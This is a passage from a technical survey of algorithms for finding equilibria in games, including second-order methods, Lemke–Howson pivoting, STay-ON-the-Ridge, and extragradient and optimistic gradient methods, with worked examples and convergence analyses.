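To get the scalar c, note that for directions with equal entries J acts as multiplication by 2. With E = 0 the Gauss-Newton step is ω/2 = (½, ½, ½, ½). J + Jᵀ acts on the same directions as multiplication by 4. Take bₓ = 0 and bᵧ = −1, which leaves player 2's block positive definite. Then player 1's part is divided by 4 and player 2's by 3:

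g = (1/8, 1/8, 1/6, 1/6),

c = (g · ω)/‖ω‖² = (7/12)/4 = 7/48.

Any shift that keeps both divisors positive gives a positive c, and B = 0 gives 1/8.

Now consider small moves along the simplex. In orthonormal coordinates u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (y₁ − y₂)/√2, the corresponding block of J is

[[−½, 1], [−1, 3/2]].

Its trace is 1 and its determinant is 1/4, so it has a double eigenvalue ½. Changes in c near uniform play have no first-order effect, because c multiplies a vector whose tangent part is zero at uniform play. Each step therefore multiplies small deviations by a matrix with double eigenvalue 1 − 7α/96, so uniform play is locally attracting.

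The top left entry, −½, is player 1's own curvature, which is negative. If player 2 keeps playing uniformly, player 1's cost is −½s², which is highest at uniform play and falls to −1/8 at either pure strategy. With α = 1 and a start at s = 0.1, t = 0, player 1 first moves away from uniform play, and s rises to about 0.12 in seven steps. By then player 2 has shifted t above s/2, which reverses player 1's incentive. After 70 steps s is below 0.01. Play is captured as in the unconstrained example, with the players' roles exchanged.

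This game has no local Nash equilibrium. Player 1's cost curves downward, so player 1 would have to play a pure strategy at an equilibrium. If player 1 plays the pure strategy s = ½, player 2's best response is t = 1/3, and player 1 then does better by reducing s. The other pure strategy fails in the same way. A method that converges only to local equilibria would therefore not converge on this game.

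The example is consistent with Theorem 5 of Gupta and colleagues, which states that SeCoND converges only to local equilibria, because uniform play counts as one under their Definition 2.4. The non-strict version of that definition's first-order condition for boundary points allows ⟨ω(z\*), z − z\*⟩ to be zero, and at uniform play the product is zero for every feasible z. Under the ordinary definition, which requires that no small deviation be profitable, the theorem's conclusion is false for this game. On a simplex, the product is zero in every feasible direction at every fully mixed first-order equilibrium. The case looks like a harmless technicality on a disc, where this happens at a rim point only if ω = 0.

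Another defect is that the method's speed depends on how one extends the payoff function to vectors that are not probabilities. Multiplying the two cancelling terms by k leaves the payoffs on the simplex unchanged, but with B = 0 the scalar becomes 1/(8k²), so k = 10 makes the method a hundred times slower.

### Working in the tangent space

The remedy is to give the strategy set an interior by measuring everything along it. For each player, choose n − 1 orthonormal vectors whose entries sum to zero and make them the columns of a matrix. For three actions, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6 will do. Put the players' matrices into one block-diagonal matrix U, and set

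ω̃ = Uᵀω and J̃ = UᵀJU.

Test for the relative interior, which means checking whether every probability is positive, and use ω̃ and J̃ in place of ω and J.

In the example, U gives the coordinates u and v. At uniform play ω̃ = 0, and J̃ is the 2 × 2 block above. Then J̃ + J̃ᵀ has −1 and 3 on its diagonal, and with the same shifts the DND step takes

u to (1 + α)u and v to (1 − α/2)v.

Player 1's distance from uniform play now grows by a factor of 1 + α per step, while player 2 returns to uniform play. The extra terms drop out of the calculation, so k no longer affects the result.

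Dropping a coordinate also gives the set an interior and preserves the signs that determine attraction or repulsion, but it changes the speeds. With x₁ as player 1's coordinate, the curvature doubles and the factor is 1 + α/2. The advantage of an orthonormal basis is that every such basis gives the same result.

It isn't enough to replace the interior test and leave ω and J in the ambient coordinates. Suppose player 1's cost is

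½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½s² + (x₁ + x₂ − 1)(x₁ − x₂),

whatever player 2 does. The last term is zero on the simplex, so the cost there is ½ + ½s² and the even split is the unique best strategy. But the term mixes the tangent and normal directions in the Hessian. From the even split, a DND step in the full coordinates with α = 0.1 and B = 0, followed by projection, leads to about (0.528, 0.472). The equilibrium is no longer even a fixed point. In tangent coordinates the step stays put.

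The repaired method still has difficulties on the faces. In the counterexample, it drives player 1 to the pure strategy x = (1, 0), where the boundary step takes over, now with tangent coordinates. This step raises player 2's first probability, as player 2 wants, but c shrinks as the probability rises. At y ≈ (0.71, 0.29) the DND step is perpendicular to ω̃, so c = 0 and the method stops, although player 2 would still gain by raising the probability to 5/6. Past the stopping point c is negative, so the step reverses both players' gradients, which brings the iterate back for small α. A usable version therefore needs a safeguard on c, such as a positive lower bound, in addition to the change of coordinates. With that safeguard, the method no longer stops at this point.

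The original trap can also reappear on a face. If player 1 has a third action that is always much worse, the counterexample lies on the edge where this action has probability zero. That edge is part of the relative boundary, where the method runs only the first-order step. To detect player 1's negative curvature, the method has to use a basis of the edge's tangent space, so it has to identify which face the current point is on.

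When unused actions tie with the ones in use, even this is not enough, because some directions are feasible while their opposites are not. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Nouiehed and colleagues that checking second-order conditions under constraints is NP-hard in general. They also showed that gradient descent from a random start can often fail to reach points that satisfy these conditions, whereas slightly perturbed gradient descent does reach them when there are no constraints.

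### Matrix games have no curvature of their own

Even in tangent coordinates, these theorems do not apply to fully mixed equilibria of matrix games, because they assume definite curvature and these equilibria have none. In xᵀAy, each player's cost is linear in its own strategy, so S = 0 and J + Jᵀ = 0. For example, matching pennies in tangent coordinates is f = 2uv, with J̃ = [[0, 2], [−2, 0]], whose eigenvalues are ±2i.

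For DND, the matrix in front of the Gauss-Newton step is then B. In matching pennies, with E = 0, the step multiplies u by 1 − α/bₓ and v by 1 − α/bᵧ. Positive shifts make the equilibrium attracting and negative ones make it repelling. With bₓ = bᵧ = α = 1, the method reaches the equilibrium in one step. But the user's choice of B determines this outcome, and the players' curvature contributes nothing.

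Local symplectic surgery comes to a near standstill. As J̃ᵀ = −J̃, the added term is −4ω̃/(4 + λ), and

h = λω̃/(2(4 + λ)).

Mazumdar and colleagues kept λ below 0.0001 in their experiments. At these values the flow follows the same circles as continuous-time GDA but at least 80,000 times more slowly, and at λ = 0 it would not move.

### Newton steps outside the simplex

For matrix games, the useful second-order information is in the constraints. If we know each player's support, meaning the actions they use, we can find an equilibrium by solving a set of linear equations. The problem is nonlinear because the supports are unknown. Interior-point methods approach this by adding barrier terms to a linear program. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead applies Newton's method to an equation built from the projection P. The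 method works in the full coordinates and lets the iterates leave the simplex.

An obvious equation would be z − P(z − γω(z)) = 0, the natural residual set to zero. Yang and colleagues reject it because the map on the left is not monotone in zero-sum games. (A map R is monotone if (z − z′) · (R(z) − R(z′)) ≥ 0 for all z and z′.) They use a residual from Douglas-Rachford splitting, a standard technique for problems with two parts that are each easy to handle separately, here the linear map ω(z) = Jz and the simplex constraints:

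R(z) = P(z) − (I + γJ)⁻¹(2P(z) − z).

R is monotone, never lengthens distances, and is piecewise linear up to constants. If R(z) = 0, then P(z) is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium ẑ gives a zero of R at the lifted point

z = ẑ − γω(ẑ).

The lifted point usually lies outside the simplex, displaced from ẑ by a vector in the normal cone. In the coin game that pays 1 or 0, when both players use fair coins, ω = (½, ½, −½, −½), and with γ = 1 the lifted point is (0, 0, 1, 1). Projecting each half onto the simplex gives back (½, ½).

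On a face, the lifted point contains both the strategy and the multipliers, which measure how much worse the unused actions are. Suppose a player has x = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and −ω = (1, 1, 0) at an equilibrium. With γ = 0.5, the player's lifted vector is (1.2, 0.8, 0), and subtracting the projection threshold τ = 0.5 gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.5). The positive entries are the probabilities, and the negative entry is −γ times the amount by which the third action falls short of the other two. Near an equilibrium without ties, small errors don't move any entry across the threshold. The method doesn't need to test whether a point is interior, because P applies the same way to every point.

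Newton's method needs a derivative of R. On each piece this follows from the matrix D, which zeroes the unused actions and subtracts the mean over the used ones:

G = D − (I + γJ)⁻¹(2D − I).

Where the derivative jumps, the method uses the matrix for one of the neighboring pieces, which is the approach known as semi-smooth Newton. Each step solves

(G + μI) Δz = −R(z),

where the regularization μ is proportional to ‖R(z)‖ and so fades near a solution. Monotonicity guarantees that G + μI is invertible for every μ > 0.

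R is affine while the supports stay fixed, so a Newton step with μ = 0 that doesn't change the supports solves the equations exactly. In matching pennies, one such step from any z whose projection is fully mixed gives the equilibrium, because G is invertible at any such z.

The theorem applies only near a solution. There, ‖R‖ after a step is at most a constant times its square before the step, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. The proof uses the piecewise linearity of R, which ensures that the distance to the nearest solution is at most a constant times ‖R‖ in that neighborhood, so the equilibrium doesn't need to be unique.

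The regularized method can diverge when it is far from a solution. Yang and colleagues therefore start with predictive regret matching plus (PRM+), a first-order method in which each player keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done, resets negative totals to zero, and plays the actions in proportion to their totals. When the duality gap falls below a threshold, they lift the current strategies and switch to Newton steps. A small duality gap ensures that ‖R‖ is small at the lifted point, with a bound whose constant depends on the payoff matrix.

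They timed the hybrid on random games with 400 × 800 actions, averaging over ten games of each kind. The times below, in seconds, are for the version of the hybrid that tunes μ during the PRM+ phase and for PRM+ with weighted averaging of its iterates.

| Duality gap | PRM+, uniform payoffs | Hybrid, uniform payoffs | PRM+, normal payoffs | Hybrid, normal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.030 | 0.385 | 0.036 | 0.691 |
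| 10⁻⁶ | 0.293 | 3.638 | 0.366 | 3.983 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.424 | 4.290 | 4.923 | 5.055 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 21.97 | 4.307 | 19.83 | 5.077 |
| 10⁻¹² | not reached | 4.323 | not reached | 5.094 |

Yang and colleagues gave PRM+ 500,000 iterations. The hybrid takes more than ten times as long as PRM+ to reach gaps down to 10⁻⁶, because it has to invert I + γJ once and then solve a linear system at every Newton step. It catches up at around 10⁻⁸ and is four to five times faster at 10⁻¹⁰, after which further digits take almost no extra time. On Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and on games that model the defense of a network, PRM+ reached high precision quickly by itself, so they based their main comparison on the random games.

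## Methods that follow faces and edges

The Newton method of Yang and colleagues finds the players' supports from a point close to an equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964, does not need to start near one. It changes the supports one action at a time, along a path that leads to an equilibrium. It works for two-player games whether or not they are zero-sum.

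### Labels

A game that isn't zero-sum needs a payoff matrix for each player. Here A lists player 1's payoffs and B lists player 2's, so each player wants large entries in their own matrix. *Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2016) uses the example below. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's, and each of the six actions has its own number.

| | Action 4 | Action 5 | Action 6 |
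|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Action 2** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

The action numbers also serve as labels. A strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it doesn't use and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the two strategies together have all the labels, because this means every action is either unused or a best response.

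For example, x = (1/3, 2/3, 0) doesn't use action 3. Against x, actions 4 and 5 each earn player 2 a payoff of 2, and action 6 earns 4/3. So x has labels 3, 4 and 5. Similarly, y = (1/2, 1/2, 0) has labels 1, 2 and 6. Together x and y have all six labels, and (x, y) is the game's only equilibrium.

### Polytopes in place of simplices

The algorithm doesn't work on the simplices themselves. Let v be the most that player 2 can earn against x. Dividing x by v gives a vector against which no action earns more than 1, and whose entries sum to 1/v. Doing the same for y leads to the two best-response polytopes

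P = { x ≥ 0 : Bᵀx ≤ **1** } and Q = { y ≥ 0 : Ay ≤ **1** }.

The condition that the entries sum to 1 is gone. For P and Q to be bounded, v must always be positive, which one can ensure by adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs. In the example, P consists of the non-negative vectors with

3x₂ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1 and 4x₁ ≤ 1,

and Q is the unit cube.

Both polytopes have an interior. For instance, P contains the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each label now corresponds to one inequality that holds with equality, and so to one flat side of a polytope. Dividing a non-zero point by the sum of its entries turns it back into a mixed strategy.

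The pair x = 0, y = 0 also has all the labels, because it uses no action. It isn't an equilibrium, since zero vectors can't be rescaled to probabilities, but it is a convenient starting point.

### Pivoting until the missing label returns

The algorithm first chooses a label to drop, say label 1. The point x then leaves the side x₁ = 0 along the one edge of P that keeps labels 2 and 3. As x₁ grows, the first inequality to become tight is 4x₁ ≤ 1, at x₁ = 1/4, so x picks up label 6. Now x and y both have label 6, so y drops it by moving along an edge of Q until it picks up another label. The algorithm alternates between the polytopes in this way until x or y picks up label 1.

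| Pivot | Point that moves | Label dropped | New point | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | (1/4, 0, 0) | 6 |
| 2 | y | 6 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | x | 3 | (1/4, 0, 1/4) | 5 |
| 4 | y | 5 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 5 | x | 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 0) | 3 |
| 6 | y | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 6 |
| 7 | x | 6 | (1/6, 1/3, 0) | 4 |
| 8 | y | 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The final x sums to 1/2 and the final y to 2, so rescaling each to sum to 1 gives (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The payoffs are the reciprocals of the original sums, so player 2 earns 2 and player 1 earns 1/2. Action 3 enters player 1's support in pivot 3 and leaves it in pivot 5. The algorithm never needs to check whether a point is in the interior, because it visits only vertices and edges.

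From pivot 2 until the end, the path misses only label 1, so player 1 uses action 1 although other actions earn more. Each strategy pair here is an exact equilibrium of a modified game in which player 1 receives a bonus for action 1 that makes up the difference. In the example, the bonus is 1 after pivot 2, 1/2 after pivot 4, 1 again after pivot 6 and 0 at the end. The path doesn't approach the equilibrium steadily, so the proof that it arrives can't rely on steady progress.

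The proof that the path ends at an equilibrium assumes the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no point of P has more labels than player 1 has actions, and likewise for Q and player 2. At a vertex pair on the path where label 1 is missing, exactly one label appears twice. The path can drop it in P or in Q, and one of these moves leads back to where the path came from, so there is exactly one way forward. The path can't return to an earlier pair, because that pair would need one more edge than it has. Since there are finitely many vertices, the path has to end, and it can only end at a pair with all the labels. This pair isn't the start, so it is an equilibrium.

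The same argument shows that a nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. For a fixed missing label, the paths join the fully labeled pairs two by two, so the number of such pairs is even. One of them is the origin, which is not an equilibrium, and the rest are the equilibria.

The argument fails when there are ties. For example, if player 2's payoff of 3 were 4, x₃ would reach 0 in pivot 5 exactly when 4x₂ reached 1, so x would gain two labels at once and the next step would be ambiguous. Extended versions of the algorithm handle such games.

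### How long the path can get

In games where player 1 wants to match player 2's action and player 2 wants to be one action ahead of player 1 around a ring, the only equilibrium uses all the actions. A search that tries supports from smallest to largest takes exponential time on these games. Lemke–Howson adds the actions one at a time and finishes in the fewest steps possible.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is very slow on some games. Savani and von Stengel (2004), in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*, construct games with d actions per player on which it needs at least on the order of (θ^(3/4))ᵈ steps for every choice of missing label, where θ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. This is about 1.43ᵈ, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ steps for d = 100.

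These games have a fully mixed equilibrium, which is easy to find by setting the payoffs of all actions equal. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) therefore extend the construction to games in which the players have different numbers of actions, where trying supports also takes exponential time on average.

### Stay-on-the-Ridge

Lemke–Howson can move along straight edges because the payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) presents STON'R, a method that follows a similar path when the payoffs are nonlinear. Player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes a smooth function f(x, y), which need not be convex in x or concave in y. The feasible set must be a hypercube, with every coordinate of z = (x, y) ranging from 0 to 1.

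Let V = −ω. As on any box, the equilibrium test works coordinate by coordinate, and coordinate j passes if Vⱼ = 0, if zⱼ = 0 and Vⱼ ≤ 0, or if zⱼ = 1 and Vⱼ ≥ 0. STON'R starts at z = (0, …, 0) and tries to make the coordinates pass one after another. While it works on coordinate i, the others are in one of three states:

- Some earlier coordinates are free to move, but STON'R keeps them stationary in the sense that Vⱼ stays 0. Call this set S.
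- The remaining earlier coordinates stay at 0 or 1, where they pass because the bound blocks them.
- All later coordinates wait at 0.

Only coordinate i and those in S move. Their direction d has to keep Vⱼ = 0 for each j in S, so it satisfies

Σₖ Jⱼₖ dₖ = 0 for each j in S,

where J is the game Jacobian and k runs over the moving coordinates. This gives one equation fewer than there are unknowns, and so leaves a line with two opposite directions. To choose between them, form a square matrix whose first columns are the gradients of the Vⱼ for j in S, restricted to the moving coordinates, and whose last column is d. STON'R picks the d for which the determinant of this matrix has the sign of (−1)^|S|.

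Expanding the determinant shows that coordinate i rises when det J_SS > 0 and falls when det J_SS < 0, where J_SS is the block of J for the coordinates in S. Suppose S contains only one coordinate, which belongs to player 1. If player 1's cost curves upward in that coordinate, coordinate i rises and player 1 follows the moving minimum. If the cost curves downward, player 1 is at a maximum and coordinate i falls. The method can therefore, and may have to, undo its own progress.

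The path continues until one of four things happens:

- **Coordinate i passes,** because Vᵢ reaches 0 or zᵢ reaches 1. STON'R goes on to coordinate i + 1, and i joins S if Vᵢ = 0.
- **A coordinate in S reaches 0 or 1** and would leave the hypercube. STON'R removes it from S and holds it at that bound.
- **A coordinate at a bound is about to stop passing,** because its Vⱼ reaches 0 and would change sign. It joins S and can move again.
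- **Coordinate i falls back to 0** without passing. STON'R returns to coordinate i − 1.

Matching pennies illustrates most of this. With p and q the probabilities of heads, V = (2 − 4q, 4p − 2). At (0, 0), V₁ = 2, so p rises to 1, where it passes. At p = 1, V₂ = 2, so q rises. When q reaches 1/2, V₁ becomes 0 and p joins S. Keeping V₁ = 0 requires q to stay at 1/2, so only p can move, and it decreases by the determinant rule. At p = 1/2, V₂ is also 0, and the path ends at the equilibrium.

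On this last stretch only player 1 moves, despite being indifferent, while player 2 would gain by raising q. GDA and the boundary step of SeCoND move along the gradient, whereas STON'R uses it only to determine when to stop or turn.

### Why it cannot cycle

No quantity steadily improves along the path, and even the number of passing coordinates can fall. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore use the same kind of parity argument that works for Lemke–Howson.

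Pivots are the points where STON'R may start a new stretch. Each pivot has at most one successor, because the rules determine the direction, and at most one predecessor, because one can trace the path backwards in only one way. The start has no predecessor, since going backwards from it leaves the hypercube. If the path returned to an earlier pivot, that pivot would have two predecessors, or the start would have one. So the path never repeats a pivot. Since there are finitely many pivots, the path must end at one without a successor, and the only such pivots are those where all coordinates pass.

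Savani and von Stengel's version of the argument for Lemke–Howson doesn't need a direction, since the algorithm keeps track of the edge it arrived on. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows that determinants also give that path a direction, and that its two ends have opposite index, where the index is a sign, +1 or −1, attached to each equilibrium.

Lemke–Howson keeps used actions tied for best and unused actions at zero, just as STON'R keeps the coordinates in S stationary and others at a bound. Lemke–Howson also allows one label to be missing, as STON'R allows coordinate i to fail the test. But Lemke–Howson works on all the actions from the start with the same missing label, whereas STON'R brings in one coordinate at a time and can go back to an earlier one.

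### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues assumes that V and its matrix of first derivatives are both Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate. It also needs three conditions on points where the coordinates in S are stationary and all others except i are at 0 or 1:

1. The gradients of the Vⱼ for j in S, restricted to the moving coordinates, are linearly independent by a fixed margin, so the direction is unique.
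2. At most one moving coordinate is at 0 or 1. This excludes ties, as nondegeneracy does for Lemke–Howson.
3. Any moving coordinate that is at 0 or 1 changes at a non-zero rate, so the path can't just graze a face.

Under these conditions, STON'R takes a finite time, bounded in terms of the problem's constants, to reach a point where every coordinate passes. Daskalakis and colleagues consider the conditions mild because small random changes to the problem should make them hold. They argue this heuristically and leave a proof as an open problem.

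The theorem describes a continuous path. For a version with finite steps, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues show that, for any desired accuracy, a small enough step size works. Neither result gives a practical bound on the running time. The 2022 version of *STay-ON-the-Ridge* proves that there are finitely many pivots by showing that small balls around the candidate points can't overlap and counting how many fit into the hypercube, a number that can grow exponentially with the dimension. Daskalakis and colleagues accept that the worst case may be no better than a grid search, but they hope that STON'R will resemble Lemke–Howson, which is usually fast despite its worst case.

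They also compared the methods on two functions of two variables. On the first, GDA and the extragradient method went into the same cycle from every start except the equilibrium itself. On the second, these two methods reached the equilibrium only when they started near it. STON'R went almost directly to the equilibrium on both functions.

### What the stopping point can miss

STON'R finds first-order Nash equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues called them local min-max equilibria in the 2022 version of their paper and later renamed them min-max critical points. The later name is less misleading, because a player may still gain by a small move.

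Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize (x − y)² and player 2 chooses y to maximize it, with both variables in [0, 1]. The game has no local Nash equilibrium, because player 1 always wants to move toward player 2 and player 2 always wants to move away. STON'R nevertheless stops at its starting point (0, 0), because the gradient is zero wherever x = y. Player 2 earns 0 there, the lowest possible payoff.

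The approximate version of the concept has the same gap. It requires that no player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ, where δ ≤ √(2ε/Λ) and Λ bounds the curvature of f. At a point where the gradient is zero, curvature can add at most Λδ²/2 to a player's payoff, which is never more than ε. Every such point therefore satisfies the definition, whatever its curvature within the bound.

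Daskalakis and colleagues give a reason for not aiming for local equilibria. A proof that a method always converges to a local equilibrium would also prove that one exists, but local equilibria need not exist. Daskalakis and colleagues know of no simple conditions under which they do.

The weakness shows up in tests by Kosohorská (2024), whose *Computing Minimax Strategies in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Strategic Games* presents the first public implementation of STON'R, written in Julia. On one function of two variables, STON'R stopped near the origin, which is a local maximum for the minimizing player and a local minimum for the maximizing player. The two players could gain a total of 50 there by switching to best responses. On a function of six variables, it stopped at a point where they could gain 8, while another first-order method found one of the points where neither player can gain anything.

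*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) extends the guarantee to any number of players and to games that aren't zero-sum, without changing the algorithm. The convergence proof uses only the properties of V, regardless of how many players' gradients V contains or whether their payoffs sum to zero. The paper also allows each coordinate its own range, which takes only a rescaling.

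The Julia program for STON'R was tested on seven games from the literature, with two to six players. Reported solve times on a laptop were between 2 and 93 milliseconds. Most runs ended at a Nash equilibrium or a local one. In one two-player game, STON'R stopped at (0, 0.497), which isn't a local equilibrium. In that game's only equilibrium, both players randomize over infinitely many strategies, following the Cantor distribution.

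### Using STON'R on simplices

If every player has two actions, dropping one coordinate from each player's mixed strategy makes the joint strategy set a hypercube. First-order Nash equilibria of normal-form games are Nash equilibria, so under the three conditions STON'R finds a Nash equilibrium of any such game, with any number of players. Lemke–Howson instead handles games with two players and any number of actions.

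With three actions, the same step gives a triangle that fills only half of the square of all (x₁, x₂) between 0 and 1. Kosohorská ran STON'R on the larger set anyway. If the result happens to be in the triangle, it is an equilibrium, because a player who can't gain with more options can't gain with fewer. But in this game, where player 1 has three actions and pays the listed amounts, it was not:

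| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| **Player 1: second action** | 4.77 | 5.92 |
| **Player 1: third action** | 8.1 | 4.13 |

STON'R returned x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.98, which leaves a probability of −0.98 for the third action. Player 1's cost there is 5.05, below the game's true value of 5.43. A negative probability subtracts one action's cost to offset another's, which no real strategy can do.

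Daskalakis and colleagues suggest a general remedy. Choose a one-to-one map H from the hypercube to the actual strategy set K, and solve the problem on the hypercube with

V′(u) = H⁻¹(P(H(u) + V(H(u)))) − u,

where P is the projection onto K. They warn that finding a smooth H with a smooth inverse can be difficult, and for a triangle it is impossible. The derivative of such a map is an invertible linear map at every point, so it can't flatten a corner into a straight edge. It would have to send the four corners of the square to four corners of the triangle. The formula has another problem even where a smooth H exists. The derivative of P jumps where a coordinate reaches a bound, so V′ isn't smooth, and the theorem requires smoothness.

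Giving up the one-to-one property doesn't help either. One can describe three probabilities by two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, as

x = (a, (1 − a)b, (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Here a is the probability of the first action, and b is the probability of choosing the second action if the player doesn't choose the first. This map is smooth, but it sends every point on the edge a = 1 to the same pure strategy, the first action. Suppose the three actions earn 2, 3 and 0, and take a = 1 and b = 0. Lowering a would shift probability to the third action, which earns less, so a passes the test. Changing b has no effect while a = 1, so b passes too. STON'R would accept the first action as a best response, although the second earns more.

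The 2026 extension covers boxes of any size but not simplices, and Kosohorská and colleagues suggest more general convex sets for future research.

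## Extragradient and optimistic gradient methods

In zero-sum games, one can stop the outward spiral of projected GDA without following a path as STON'R does. It is enough to step along the gradient from a point slightly ahead of the current one. The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and then steps again from the original point:

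z̄ₖ = P(zₖ − γω(zₖ)),  zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − γω(z̄ₖ)).

Optimistic GDA, from a 1980 paper by Leonid Popov, needs only one new gradient per step, because its trial step reuses the gradient from the previous trial point:

z̄ₖ = P(zₖ − γω(z̄ₖ₋₁)),  zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ − γω(z̄ₖ)).

Away from the faces, the trial points of optimistic GDA follow a single rule,

z̄ₖ₊₁ = z̄ₖ − 2γω(z̄ₖ) + γω(z̄ₖ₋₁).

This is a GDA step plus a correction, which assumes that the gradient will change next time by as much as it just did.

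### Matching pennies with a look-ahead

As before, let u = p − 1/2 and v = q − 1/2. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, with γ = 0.1, a GDA step moves (u, v) from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.02), which is slightly further from the equilibrium. Extragradient uses (0.1, 0.02) only as a trial point. Player 2 shows heads slightly more often there, which gives player 1 a reason to show heads less often. The actual step therefore moves from (0.1, 0) to (0.096, 0.02), and the distance to the equilibrium falls from 0.1 to about 0.098.

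In general, one extragradient step away from the faces is

u′ = (1 − 4γ²)u − 2γv,  v′ = (1 − 4γ²)v + 2γu.

Extragradient adds a pull towards the center to the GDA step. This pull reduces the distance to the center by a fraction 4γ², while the sideways motion increases it by only about 2γ², so the point moves closer. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 − 4γ² + 16γ⁴), which is below 1 for 0 < γ < 1/2. For optimistic GDA, the long-run factor per step is √((1 + √(1 − 16γ²))/2) for γ up to 1/4.

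| Step size γ | GDA | Extragradient | Optimistic GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.020 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| 0.25 | 1.118 | 0.901 | 0.707 |
| 0.35 | 1.221 | 0.866 | 1.291 |

At step size γ = 0.1, extragradient needs about 71 gradient evaluations to halve the distance to the equilibrium, while optimistic GDA needs about 33. But optimistic GDA stops converging at γ ≈ 0.29, where extragradient still works well.

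In a larger game, motion away from the faces splits into independent rotations, one for each singular value σ of the payoff matrix along the tangent directions. Extragradient shrinks each rotation by √(1 − γ²σ² + γ⁴σ⁴) per step, so the smallest non-zero singular value, σ_min, determines the long-run speed. For γ = 1/(4σ_max), *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) bounds the factor per step by 1 − (σ_min/σ_max)²/64. For optimistic GDA without constraints, *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) shows that the rate depends only on the singular values and the step size, not on the number of actions. Optimistic GDA converges faster with larger steps up to 1/(2σ_max), which is 1/4 in matching pennies.

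### Zero-sum games as alternating projections

Directions with σ = 0 do not move, so optimistic GDA without constraints converges to the point of the subspace {Ay = 0, Aᵀx = 0} nearest to its start. If the game has value zero and a fully mixed equilibrium, its equilibria are the pairs of mixed strategies in that subspace. The algorithm in *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* looks for one using John von Neumann's method for finding a point in the intersection of two sets, which projects onto each set in turn. It alternates between many unconstrained steps of optimistic GDA, which project onto the subspace, and the projection P onto the pairs of mixed strategies.

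Suppose player 1's two actions cost y₁ − 2y₂ and 2y₂ − y₁. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is (2/3, 1/3), and the subspace for y is the line through the origin and (2, 1). If the method starts at y = (0, 1), it moves first to the nearest point on the line, (0.4, 0.2), and then to the nearest mixed strategy, (0.6, 0.4). The next two rounds give (0.66, 0.34) and (0.666, 0.334). Each round divides the error by ten, and the angle between the line and the simplex determines this factor.

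The number of rounds and the number of steps per round both grow with log(1/ε), so reaching an ε-approximate equilibrium takes on the order of log²(1/ε) steps in total, up to smaller factors. The paper describes a reduction from arbitrary games to games with value zero and a fully mixed equilibrium, but calls it trivial only "in principle".

### What decreases when there are constraints

If the method projects at every step, the proof that it converges has to handle the faces. Without constraints there is a short argument that the length of ω never increases under extragradient. It applies whenever ω is monotone and L-Lipschitz, meaning that ω changes by at most L times the distance moved. Write ω, ω̄ and ω⁺ for the gradients at zₖ, z̄ₖ and zₖ₊₁. The step itself is −γω̄, so monotonicity gives

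ω̄ · (ω⁺ − ω) ≤ 0.

The trial point and the new point differ by γ(ω̄ − ω). If γL ≤ 1, the Lipschitz condition then gives

‖ω̄ − ω⁺‖ ≤ ‖ω̄ − ω‖.

Squaring this and cancelling ‖ω̄‖² leaves

‖ω⁺‖² ≤ ‖ω‖² + 2ω̄ · (ω⁺ − ω) ≤ ‖ω‖².

On a simplex ω need not vanish at an equilibrium, so its length measures nothing useful. The natural residual does vanish there, but Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, found that it can rise from one extragradient step to the next even in simple bilinear games. The same is true of the duality gap. They used the tangent residual instead, which is what remains of −ω after removing its normal-cone part:

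r_tan(z) = min { ‖ω(z) + n‖ : n in N(z) }.

On a fully mixed profile, this is the length of the tangent-space gradient. On a face, it ignores any push towards a negative probability.

The tangent residual bounds both the natural residual and the duality gap. A projected step of size γ moves the point by at most γ r_tan(z), so the natural residual is at most γ r_tan(z), with equality if the step crosses no face. The duality gap is at most 2 r_tan(z), because two profiles are at most 2 apart and the normal part of −ω cannot add to any feasible gain.

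Cai and colleagues proved that extragradient never increases the tangent residual, for any closed convex feasible set and any γ < 1/L. This holds even though the residual is discontinuous and can drop abruptly when a probability reaches zero, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

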